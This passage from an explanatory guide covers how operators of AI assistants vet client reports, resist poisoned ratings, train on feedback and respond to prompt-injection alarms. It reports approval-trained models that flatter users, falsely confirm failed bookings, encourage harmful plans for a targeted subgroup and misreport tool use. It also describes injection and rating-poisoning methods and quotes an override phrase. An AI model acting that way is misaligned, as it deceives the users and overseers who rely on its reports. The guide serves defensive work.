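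If the operator eliminates every obvious error, flags on wrong answers fall by 95%, from 600 to 30, but the number of wrong answers falls by only 25%. An operator that measured progress by confirmed reports would conclude that it had almost solved the problem.

Random audits correct this. In this example, a random sample of 500 unflagged answers would include about ten wrong ones, seven or eight of them convincing. Finding ten would put the error rate among unflagged answers between about 1% and 3.6%. The reviewers have to check each answer against a source, or they will miss the same errors that clients miss.

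### From a report to a usable label

A report becomes useful once someone has established what was wrong and why. Suppose an airline's assistant tells customers that they can cancel a ticket free of charge within 48 hours, when the limit is 24. The operator receives two thumbs-downs, a form marked "inaccurate" and a ticket from a travel agency that lost $2,300. (The case is invented.)

1. **Merge duplicates.** All four reports dispute the same claim, so they become one case. The case keeps the number of reports and of separate accounts, which help to show how widely the error has spread and whether someone is submitting reports in bulk.

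2. **Reproduce the answer.** The reviewer reruns the logged prompt ten times, with the same documents and model version, and gets the 48-hour claim nine times. A failure to reproduce an answer doesn't refute the report. If a model makes an error one time in ten, ten reruns will miss it 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). The logged answer is still evidence of what the client saw.

3. **Check the claim.** The reviewer compares the disputed sentence with the airline's conditions on the day of the answer, and records the source and its date. The client's correction needs the same check, because clients can be wrong too. For a report of toxic output, the standard is the policy version in force at the time. If the answer quotes a slur that the policy allows in a summary, the reviewer records that the answer complied and that the client objected. Many such cases may be a reason to change the policy.

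4. **Grade severity.** The grade should depend on the likely damage and the number of people exposed, with little weight on how angry the report is. The false limit costs money and affects anyone who asks about cancellation, so it ranks above a wrong airport lounge opening time that drew twenty complaints.

5. **Assign a cause.** The reviewer changes one thing at a time and reruns the prompt, as in the table below.

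| Suspected cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Remove the retrieved documents | The error remains |
| Retrieved document | Correct the document | The error disappears |
| Injection | Remove only the suspected instruction | The error disappears |
| Filter | Compare the raw answer with the delivered one | The raw answer was right |

In the airline's case, the assistant had retrieved an old help page with the 48-hour limit. With a corrected page, all ten reruns gave the right answer. Labeling the report only "wrong answer" would suggest that the model needs retraining, though it had repeated its source accurately. Filters can also cause false answers by omission. A toxicity filter that deletes a sentence containing "overdose" may remove the maximum dose from an otherwise correct answer.

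Some cases have two causes, and some reports can't be settled because the record is missing or the experts disagree. A separate label for unresolved cases is better than a guess, which would end up in the next test set as if it were a fact.

An operator with thousands of reports will want an LLM judge to do part of this work, but the judge's accuracy can depend heavily on the information it receives. Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted errors in good answers and had a model revise each answer twice, once with a user's complaint and once without. In 205 cases, only the revision based on the complaint fixed the error. A judge that saw the question and both revisions chose the fixed one in just 54.6% of these cases. When a judge also received an explanation of how to fix the error, its verdicts on whether a revision had fixed it agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.81).

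That agreement fell to 0.24 on complaints from real conversations, which often don't explain the problem. The judge can reasonably handle reports that identify a specific claim, with the relevant source passage in its prompt, while people handle vague or serious ones. Reports, like log records, can contain injections aimed at the judge.

### Manipulated ratings

Some people rate answers to change the model or to get true information removed. In an early case from 2016, users deliberately corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (2025) recounts that Tay began to post offensive tweets after interacting with trolls, and that Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours. The trolls used messages, but users could do similar harm through ratings if a system learns from them.

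Zhang and colleagues describe a travel agent (the software kind) that learns from ratings which flight providers users prefer. An attacker's network of automated accounts gives five stars whenever it picks an overpriced scam provider and one star whenever it picks a legitimate one. They suggest watching for these signs:

- Ratings arrive in bursts or at fixed intervals, which suggests a script.
- One region or range of internet addresses suddenly produces far more ratings of one kind, for example a 400% rise in five-star ratings for a single tool.
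- Accounts with little standing submit ratings at an unusual rate.
- Less safe answers get higher ratings than safer ones.

Each sign has innocent explanations. If a university class tries an assistant during a seminar, the class's ratings will come in a burst from one address range. Before discarding such ratings, a reviewer should read some of the rated answers and check whether the ratings fit them. Students will probably ask different questions and disagree about the answers, while a script tends to give high ratings to the same thing every time.

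An attacker can avoid the first three signs by using older accounts and spacing the ratings out. A pattern of high ratings for unsafe answers is harder to hide, because rewarding those answers is the purpose of that kind of attack. The pattern can also appear without coordination, since some ordinary users praise a model for answering requests it should have refused. In either case, the operator shouldn't count those ratings as evidence of quality. This sign won't reveal the scam provider, because recommending an expensive flight doesn't look unsafe, so someone has to check whether the highly rated provider is legitimate.

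In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) found in laboratory experiments that one ordinary user's ratings could be enough to change what a feedback-trained model states as fact. Limiting how much any account can contribute therefore helps, but it doesn't replace checking the content. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) calculates mathematical limits on how far malicious ratings can shift a system that learns from them. Its test on helpfulness ratings used a very simple scoring model, so the method is not yet ready to protect a commercial chatbot.

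False reports can be as damaging as false praise. A manufacturer's staff might repeatedly mark an accurate answer about a product recall as harmful. They would succeed if the operator hides any answer with enough reports, but if it checks the claim first, the reports only take up some reviewing time.

### What companies disclose

Outsiders can learn very little about what clients report. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators, one of which concerns feedback. A company gets the point if it discloses how users can submit feedback and publishes a summary of the main categories. This standard is easy to meet. The index's sample answer lists slow responses, excessive refusals and outdated information as what users mainly report, and links to a more detailed breakdown, but it doesn't give the number of reports or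 the share that proved correct.

In 2025, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic earned the index's point for summarizing user feedback. OpenAI said that it published no summary, and Anthropic told the index's team that it was "unable to provide a summary". Both companies do collect feedback, through thumbs buttons and a written channel.

The feedback indicator is one of seven on monitoring after release. The others cover bug bounties, disclosure of flaws, legal protection for researchers, security incidents, misuse incidents and work with governments. IBM scored 100% on the group, so it must have published a feedback summary. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI scored 0%. Scores in between don't reliably show whether a company earned the feedback point, as OpenAI scored 71% and Anthropic 57% without it. The four companies that scored 0% didn't submit their own reports. Wan and colleagues searched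 public sources instead and may have missed something, although each company had a chance to correct its score.

Organisations that develop or deploy advanced AI can also describe how they manage risks through the G7 Hiroshima process's reporting framework, which the OECD hosts. Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) opens with a question about how the company defines and classifies risks. Such answers can explain a company's procedures, but they are harder to compare than the index's points. A client choosing a supplier would learn more by asking how many reports the supplier received in the last quarter, what share it confirmed, and how long the confirmed errors took to fix.

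## Training the model on client feedback

Correcting the old help page fixed the airline assistant's answers without retraining the model. Training is appropriate when the reviewer's tests indicate that the problem is in the model itself, for example when a legal assistant keeps citing a repealed regulation after the reviewer has removed the retrieved documents. The checked report can then be used as a corrected example, a preference pair, part of a reward signal (a score used in training to make some answers more likely and others less) or a question in a test set.

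### From a report to training data

| Use of the report | What the operator needs | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected example | The prompt and a verified answer | Factual errors with a right answer that someone can look up | Doesn't directly discourage the wrong answer |
| Preference pair | The prompt, a better answer and a worse one | Harmful answers, and factual errors that the model keeps repeating | Trains only the comparison between the two |
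| Reward signal learned from ratings | Many thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings | Length, format and clarity | Rewards whatever clients like, including flattery |
| Test question | The prompt and a standard for judging answers | Factual errors and harm | Finds the fault but doesn't repair it |

Fine-tuning on corrected examples raises the probability of every token in the verified answer. One example is rarely enough for the legal assistant, because the model may learn to give the corrected answer only to that wording of the question. The operator should add other wordings, along with questions about events before the repeal, to which the old regulation still applies. Prices and cancellation limits change too often for this method, so they belong in a document that the model retrieves.

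A harmful answer seldom has one right replacement, so a pair of answers, one marked as better than the other, is more useful. If a model wrote a slur in reply to an angry customer, the operator can pair that reply with a calm one. Training only on such pairs could teach the model to refuse any request that contains abuse. It would then refuse the school welfare officer from the first section, who wants a summary of a threatening message. The training data should therefore also include pairs in which a faithful summary is marked as better than a refusal.

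### The objective for preference pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train on pairs. For a prompt *x* with a better answer *y*⁺ and a worse answer *y*⁻, training minimises

*L* = −log σ( β × [ log( π(*y*⁺|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁺|*x*) ) − log( π(*y*⁻|*x*) / π₀(*y*⁻|*x*) ) ] )

averaged over all pairs. Here π(*y*|*x*) is the probability that the model in training gives answer *y*, and π₀(*y*|*x*) is the probability that a frozen copy from before training gives it. As in the formula for probes, σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)). A small β lets the model drift further from the copy.

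At the start, the model and the copy are identical, so the square bracket is 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose training then makes the answer with the current regulation twice as likely and the answer with the repealed one half as likely. The bracket is now log 2 + log 2 = 1.39, and with β = 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

The loss would be the same if the right answer had become half as likely and the wrong one an eighth as likely. The model would then have shifted towards some third answer, which may also be wrong. The operator therefore has to check that the right answer has become more likely, and can add ordinary fine-tuning on it if it hasn't.

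### Ratings without a pair

Clients usually rate a single answer, so a thumbs-down arrives without a better alternative. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) can use such ratings. Its loss for one answer is

*L* = 1 − σ( *f* × β × (*r* − *z*) )

where *f* is 1 for a thumbs-up and −1 for a thumbs-down, *r* is the log of how much more likely the answer has become since the start of training, and *z* measures how far the model as a whole has drifted. A thumbs-up raises the probability of the entire answer, including any false sentence that the client didn't notice. In the last section's example, clients flagged convincing errors no more often than right answers, so ratings would give training almost no reason to avoid them.

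An operator can also train a separate model to predict ratings and use its predictions as one reward signal among several. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes reinforcement learning of this kind. The model being trained writes several answers to a prompt, the reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The signals can cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights affect what the model learns.

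### How much weight ratings can carry

Suppose a client asks for an opinion on a business plan with a serious flaw (the scores are invented). An accurate answer that points out the flaw scores 0.8 on the primary signal, which rewards correct and useful answers, and 0.4 on predicted ratings. A flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings carry a share *w* of the total weight, the combined rewards are:

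accurate: 0.8(1 − *w*) + 0.4*w* = 0.8 − 0.4*w*

flattering: 0.6(1 − *w*) + 0.9*w* = 0.6 + 0.3*w*

The two are equal at *w* = 2/7, or about 29%. Moving 30% of the weight to ratings gives 0.68 for the accurate answer and 0.69 for the flattering one, which reverses their order.

Flattery becomes more common well before that point. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for drifting from the original model. With the usual penalty, training would in theory end with each answer's probability proportional to its original probability times e^(reward/β), where β is the weight of the penalty. The next table assumes that the model was equally likely to give either answer before training and that β is 0.05.

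| Weight on ratings | Reward, accurate | Reward, flattering | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 2% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.63 | 7% |
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.66 | 23% |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.69 | 55% |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 | 95% |

At 20%, the accurate answer still earns the higher reward, but the model gives the flattering answer in nearly a quarter of cases. Real training stops before this end point, so the shares are only a guide. An operator should count the trained model's flattering answers as well as check which answer earns the higher reward.

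### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran into this problem with GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. Its usual practice was to test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model and evaluate the result. The April update combined changes intended to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One of them added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. (Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.)

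The checks before release mostly looked good. Results on fixed test questions raised no concern, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. However, OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The test therefore partly measured the same approval that the new signal had rewarded, so it was poor evidence that the signal was safe to add.

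Some expert testers had reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time but had no release test for it. It launched the update because users had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began the rollout.
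- **Friday, April 25:** It completed the rollout and started two days of monitoring early use and feedback.
- **Sunday, April 27:** It concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly.
- **Monday, April 28:** It began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.
- **Friday, May 2:** It published its detailed account.

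Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A toxicity detector would probably have passed most of these answers, since agreeing warmly with someone's bad idea isn't abusive.

OpenAI then changed its release review. It committed to blocking a release over hallucination, deception, unreliability or personality problems, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results are good. It began adding sycophancy tests and said it would give hands-on testing more weight. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates and promised to announce even subtle changes, along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

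Neither account covers a version trained without the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the change came from that signal. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and still considered the signal often useful.

The business-plan example shows how two changes can each pass a test alone but fail when combined. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 1 and a developer adds a ratings signal with a weight of 0.25. Ratings then make up 20% of the total, and the accurate answer still scores higher. A colleague separately tests another signal with the same weight as ratings that favours flattery just as much, and gets the same result. When they add both signals, the primary signal still has a weight of 1, but the new signals make up 33% of the total and the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.67.

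### Models trained only for approval

In late 2024, Williams, Carroll and colleagues produced a much more extreme version in the laboratory (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They used KTO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, over several rounds of conversations with users simulated by language models. User approval was the only reward.

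In one setting, the assistant tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the assistant badly when it admitted the error, and within a few rounds of training it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. A client who rates the answer immediately can't catch this, but an operator that logs tool outputs could by comparing the tool's error with the assistant's answer.

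In another setting, users discussed harmful plans, such as returning to drug use. When only 2% of them rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage those users and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It told them apart by the description of their character in the prompt. The model scored no differently from the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because the tests contained nothing to trigger the behaviour.

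Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in safety training data, even as 75% of the total, did little to reduce harmful behaviour but improved scores on standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was. Using an LLM judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, and it stopped the false booking confirmations. But the model then learned to talk users out of booking at all, for example by questioning whether they wanted to visit New York in such weather. The judge was worse at recognising this as harmful, and comparing the conversation with the tool log wouldn't reveal it either.

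These experiments used old, small models, and the researchers chose situations in which honesty and approval conflict. They acknowledge that some simulated ratings were unrealistic. The results therefore don't indicate how often a commercial model would behave this way. They do show that average ratings and general benchmarks can miss harm to a small group, which is a reason to read some of the most highly rated conversations before training on them. The paper also cites a study by Wen and colleagues, which used human evaluators and found that training on human feedback can teach a model to convince them that wrong answers are right.

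Developers now test for failures like the false booking. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which a model gets a task that requires web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The test checks whether the model's final message discloses that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI doesn't attribute these failures to training on user ratings, but any operator that trains on ratings should run such a test before and after training.

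### Poisoned ratings

Hillel and colleagues tested how far false ratings can change what a model states as fact. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with KTO on 2,000 rated answers, 10% of which came from a simulated attacker. Before training, the model chose a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of two-option questions. After training, it did so in 51% or 65%, depending on the attack. Guessing would give 50%, so the weaker attack mainly removed the model's confidence in the right answer. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a routine check of the new model would not have revealed the attack.

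Adding honest ratings didn't solve the problem. With false financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false statement 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoning. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples, not their share, so a limit of five training examples per account would work equally well for a service with millions of clients. An attacker would need at least 20 accounts to supply 100 examples.

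The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words, as it does with real clients. In most configurations, the false facts didn't appear at all. Even when half of 10,000 examples were poisoned, the model repeated the false facts in only 16% of answers. With DPO instead of KTO, false facts appeared in 5% of open-ended answers. Insecure code was the exception, and the trained model used an unsafe setting in 60% of its open-ended solutions. An operator of a coding assistant therefore has more reason to worry than one whose clients ask for facts, and should scan highly rated code for security flaws before training on it.

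### Learning from real conversations

A client's next message contains more information than a thumb. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, turned WildChat conversations into preference pairs:

1. A language model finds user messages that ask for another attempt and explain what was missing or wrong. These make up 26.5% of all user messages.
2. The model in training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, rewrites its earlier answer with the user's message in view.
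3. A reward model scores both versions, and the software discards the pair if the rewrite scores lower. Further filters remove pairs of poor quality.
4. DPO trains the model to prefer the rewrite to the original. The prompt also includes a summary of the user's preferences from earlier conversations.

To test the method on reasoning, Jin and colleagues simulated users who pointed to a faulty step in a mathematical solution without giving the right answer. Training on the resulting rewrites raised average accuracy on four benchmarks from 26.5% to 31.8%. The result is encouraging for using client reports, many of which identify an error without correcting it. They also found that filtering was essential and that training on pairs worked better than fine-tuning on the better answers alone.

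The method never checks a user's claim against a source. If a traveller wrongly insists that the free cancellation limit is 48 hours, the rewrite may repeat the error, and a reward model given the traveller's preferences may score it highly. The operator would then train the model on a false answer. For factual disputes, the operator should insert the reviewer's check between steps 1 and 2, and give the model the verified correction instead of the client's message.

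Agents pose a different problem because a live task usually happens only once. If an assistant has rearranged a client's files and the client is unhappy, nobody knows how the client would have rated another approach. *Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (2026) proposes that the agent make further attempts internally and use the client's one piece of feedback to score them itself. More attempts improve the chance of finding a better approach, but the agent may also pick one that it has scored too highly. The client doesn't rate these extra attempts, so an operator using the method should have people check a sample of the agent's scores.

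### Test sets from flagged conversations

Flagged conversations can also measure a model without training it. OpenAI removes identifying details from ChatGPT conversations that users have flagged for factual errors, and has new models answer them. OpenAI measures both whether the new answer contains any factual error and whether it repeats the specific error that the user reported. Four releases in 2026 came with results:

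| Model | Compared with | Result on user-flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Instant (May) | GPT-5.3 Instant | 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | GPT-5.5 | Slightly fewer errors; repeated the reported error significantly less often |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 60% lower |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-5.5 Instant | Error rates about 30% lower |
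| GPT-6 Astra (September) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Substantially fewer errors; significantly less likely to repeat the reported error |

The May result comes from OpenAI's launch announcement, and the August results come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on that month's updates. These gains don't show that training on flagged conversations works, because OpenAI doesn't attribute them to that training, and the newer models are better in many other ways.

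A test set like this also favours new models. Suppose two models each answer 2% of questions wrongly, and their errors occur independently. If the set contains only the old model's errors, and the old model always repeats them, the old model will fail every question while the new one fails about 2%. The new model will look fifty times better although the two are equally accurate. This could partly explain the July result, since GPT-5.6 Sol improved much more clearly on the reported errors than on errors in general.

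In the August report, OpenAI also tested both models on fact-heavy conversations that it had not selected for user complaints. Error rates fell about as much as on the flagged conversations, by roughly 60% for Sol and 30% for Luna, so selection by users probably doesn't explain most of the improvement. An operator can run the same check by adding a few hundred randomly chosen questions with verified answers to its flagged ones.

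The number of questions matters too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI's launch post for Astra first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2%, then 4.2% again. The rate for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card didn't give the number of test items for OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark. It isn't clear whether this benchmark includes the flagged conversations. If each item counts as one answer, rates of 12.2% and 4.2% would mean about six errors against two on 50 items, which could easily be chance, but 122 against 42 on 1,000 items, which is very unlikely to be.

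If the operator also trains on flagged conversations, it has to keep its test questions separate from the training data. Splitting the reports at random isn't enough, because several clients may have reported the same false claim in different words. All reports of one claim should go to the same side of the split, and the newest reports make the best test because no earlier training run can have included them.

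OpenAI builds its harm tests from difficult production conversations in which earlier models gave poor answers, though it doesn't say how many came from user reports. These tests show why a release needs separate results for each kind of problem. The August version of GPT-5.6 Sol made far fewer factual errors than the model it replaced, but its score for avoiding disallowed sexual content fell from 0.970 to 0.914, and its score for gore fell from 0.827 to 0.765. Its hate score, 0.982, did not change significantly. OpenAI added a safeguard outside the model against graphic sexual content.

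### Replaying ordinary conversations

Developers can estimate how common a fault is by replaying ordinary traffic, but not from flagged conversations, because users chose those for being bad. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking recent conversations, removing the old model's last answer, having the new model write a replacement and counting undesired behaviour. OpenAI applied this method to about 1.3 million conversations from users who let it use their data to improve its models.

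The predicted rates typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, so a behaviour predicted in 15 of 100,000 messages might occur in only 10. The largest errors were about ten times worse. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in the GPT-5.4 study, the method predicted the direction of change 92% of the time for behaviours whose frequency changed by at least a factor of 1.5. Replay would also have revealed a new fault in GPT-5.1 before release. That model sometimes used a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a web search.

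The method can't measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, so it would miss a rare but dangerous answer that a single client report might reveal. It also needs a grader that checks for the right behaviour. Replaying conversations with the April 2025 version of GPT-4o would have produced many sycophantic answers, but an operator would have had to check for sycophancy to count them. An operator with little traffic of its own can start with public data. When OpenAI replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, the average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for its own recent traffic.

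### Training on reports or only testing with them

Using client feedback only to find faults, and never for training, would avoid most of the damage that approval-seeking and poisoned ratings can do. It would also waste free corrections from clients on questions that paid labellers might never think of. Jin and colleagues found that WildChat's requests were more varied than those in two widely used sets of labelled preferences. And once a test has found that the legal assistant cites repealed law, someone still has to write training examples to fix it.

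A better approach is to select training questions from clients' reports and use verified sources to determine the answers. This training doesn't reward the model for pleasing the client, and a false report adds no training data if the reviewer rejects it. Random audits are still necessary because clients influence which errors get fixed.

Checking flagged answers takes a lot of time. In the earlier example, clients flagged 2,560 answers, of which 600 were wrong. At ten minutes per answer, reviewers would spend about 427 hours, or 43 minutes for each usable correction. Avoiding this work is the main argument for training on raw ratings, but the 1,960 flagged answers that were right would then count as bad.

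Raw ratings can have a limited role on matters that clients judge best, such as length and format. The operator can first discard any answer that scores too low on the primary signal and then use ratings to choose among the rest. In the business-plan example, a minimum score of 0.7 would exclude the flattering answer however much clients liked it. Williams and colleagues' booking experiment suggests that a model may still learn to please clients in subtler ways that pass the filter, so the operator should keep testing for flattery after training.

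Users disagree even about how long an answer should be. Among 5,000 WildChat users, 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred long, detailed ones. Training on everyone's ratings would push the model towards longer answers for all users, while a length setting that each client controls would satisfy both groups without any training.

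## Acting on alarms and reports: blocking, repair and changes to deployment policy

Retraining takes days or weeks, but an application has to respond almost at once when a detector flags an email or an answer. The operator therefore chooses a response in advance for each kind of alarm, and people look for the cause afterwards. When attacks are rare, most alarms are false, so the response has to be tolerable even when nothing is wrong.

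### Responses to an alarm

| Response | Cost if the alarm is false | How it can fail if the alarm is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the flagged text | The answer lacks something the user needed | Copies that the detector missed stay in the prompt |
| Keep the text and add a warning for the model | Close to nothing | The model may follow the injection anyway |
| Stop the answer | The user gets half an answer or none | The user may already have read the abuse |
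| Block one action and let the agent continue | One more attempt | The agent may reach the same result by another route |
| Ask the user | An interruption | The user may approve out of habit |
| Remove a tool | Every task that needs the tool fails | The attacker can use the tools that remain |
| Send the case to a reviewer | Reviewing time, and someone reads private text | The damage may happen before anyone looks |

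Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes how its assistant, Gemini, chooses between dropping text and refusing to answer. If every file or email that a request needs contains malicious instructions, Gemini gives no answer. If only some do, it leaves those out and answers from the rest. It also tells the user that it stopped something and links to an explanation.

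The notice matters because a summary that silently omits an email can mislead the user. It also exposes an easy form of sabotage, in which someone pastes "ignore your previous instructions" at the bottom of a complaint so that a detector that drops flagged text will keep the complaint out of the summary.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a probe that checks each tool output for prompt injection. If an output looks like an injection, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, keeps the text but warns the model to distrust it and return to what the user asked for. A false alarm therefore does little harm, so the operator can set a low threshold. The protection depends on how well the model heeds the warning, so Claude Code also checks what the agent does.

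### Blocking an action without ending the task

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second language model checks risky actions before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool outputs or the agent's explanations. An injection in a web page therefore can't reach it directly, and the agent's explanations can't lead it to a bad decision. But without the tool outputs, it can't distinguish an account number the agent found in a database from one the agent made up.

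When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software stops the agent and asks a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the session.

The check has two stages, like the cascades described earlier. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the fast first stage blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the slower second stage reduced that to 0.4%. If errors were independent and each block ended the session, a 0.4% rate would stop about 55% of harmless sessions with 200 checked actions. Because a block usually requires only one retry, most of those sessions can finish.

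The second stage also lets more dangerous actions through. The full system missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, though with so few examples the true rate could be from about 8% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as approved by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up" proposed code doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history.

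### Asking the user

When neither detection nor a fixed rule is enough, Microsoft (2025) relies on the user's explicit consent, which protects users who read what they approve. For example, Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to send it.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to see whether they would reject dangerous ones. Partway through each session, the software replaced one permission prompt with a prompt for a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected the command in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

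The testers caught only six dangerous commands that auto mode allowed. Requiring both checks would therefore have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would also have interrupted everyone throughout the day.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less at stake than people working on their own code. But the share of dangerous commands they rejected also fell within sessions, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which looks like fatigue. Real users of Claude Code reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests, so people seem to read questions that are less frequent and more substantial.

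An operator should ask users to confirm only actions that are hard to reverse, and should show them any details that would make them refuse. For example, "Pay $5 to account K-1190? You asked only for a summary" is a much better prompt than "Allow PaymentTool?"

### Google's repair cycle for Workspace

An immediate response stops one attack, while a repair should stop its successors. The most detailed public account of such repairs comes from Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, which covers Gemini in Gmail, Docs and Google's other office software:

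1. **Collect attacks.** Google gets them from its own testers, from software that generates and refines attacks, from outside researchers whom it pays for reports, and from public disclosures.
2. **Catalogue them.** Staff reproduce each attack, check for duplicates, classify it by technique and impact, and assign it to someone.
3. **Write variants.** A tool called Simula generates synthetic versions of the attack for training and testing.
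4. **Apply a quick rule.** A central policy engine controls which actions need confirmation, which links to remove and which tools may follow one another. Staff can change these settings, or remove text that matches a known pattern, without retraining anything.
5. **Retrain the classifiers** on some of the variants and test them on others.
6. **Revise the prompts** of detectors that use a language model.
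7. **Harden Gemini** by training it to ignore the injected instructions and carry out the user's request.
8. **Simulate attacks** on several Workspace applications, with and without the new defence.

The quick rules deserve more attention than their place in the list suggests, because some of them prevent the damage whatever the attacker writes. In a variant of the link attack described earlier, the private data goes into the address of an image, which the user's browser fetches without a click. If the attacker rephrases the attack, a rule against one wording fails, but a rule against displaying external images still works. Google has such a rule and says that EchoLeak, the 2025 image attack on Copilot, therefore doesn't apply to Gemini. The rule also blocks harmless external images.

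Gavish describes separate training and validation sets for the retrained classifiers but doesn't explain how Google divides the attack variants between them. If variants of one attack end up in both sets, the test will overstate the classifier's performance, as BIPIA overstated PIGuard's. Reserving whole families of attacks for validation is safer.

A repaired system must also withstand attackers who adapt to the repair. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025) reports that several defences worked well against fixed attacks but much less well against attacks designed to get around them. One was Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that marks outside text so the model can distinguish it from the user's request.

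Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes software that simulates such an attacker. In the test, a user has mentioned a passport number to an email assistant, and the attacker tries to make the assistant send it out. An attacking model writes a malicious email, receives a score for how close the email came to succeeding, and rewrites it. The finished email must then work on conversations the attacker has never seen.

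Gavish gives no absolute rates for detection or successful attacks. The only figure in the account is a 75% increase in synthetic data generation, which doesn't measure protection. An outsider can't tell whether a typical repair cuts successful attacks from 20% to 10% or from 0.2% to 0.1%.

### The cycles at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft

| Company and product | Main sources of new attacks | What it repairs | Published success rates before and after |
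|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Workspace | Testers, attack software, paid researchers, public reports | Rules, classifiers, prompts, model | No |
| OpenAI, Atlas | A model trained to attack; attacks seen in use | Model, monitoring, instructions, system safeguards | No |
| Anthropic, Claude for Chrome | Testers, outside contests | Model, classifiers, the response to an alarm | Yes |
| Microsoft, Copilot | Outside researchers' reports, a public attack contest | Routes by which data can leave, classifiers | No |

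OpenAI's attacking model has an advantage over outside attackers because it can try an injection on a simulated copy of the browser agent and read the agent's full reasoning before revising the attack. In one case it planted an email that made the agent send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent on such attacks and uses records of them to improve its monitoring. When OpenAI observes real attackers, it can imitate their methods in the same cycle of attack and training.

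Microsoft relies more on fixed rules. After the researcher Johann Rehberger reported that Copilot could leak data through images, the company blocked that route and then looked for variants, such as certain untrusted links. It also sends injection alarms to its general security software, where staff can connect them with other signs of the same attack.

Only Anthropic published what a repair achieved. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it compared its browser extension's original safeguards with improved ones, using an attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. The percentages are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

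| Model | No safeguards | Original safeguards | Improved safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8 | 10.8 | 1.9 |
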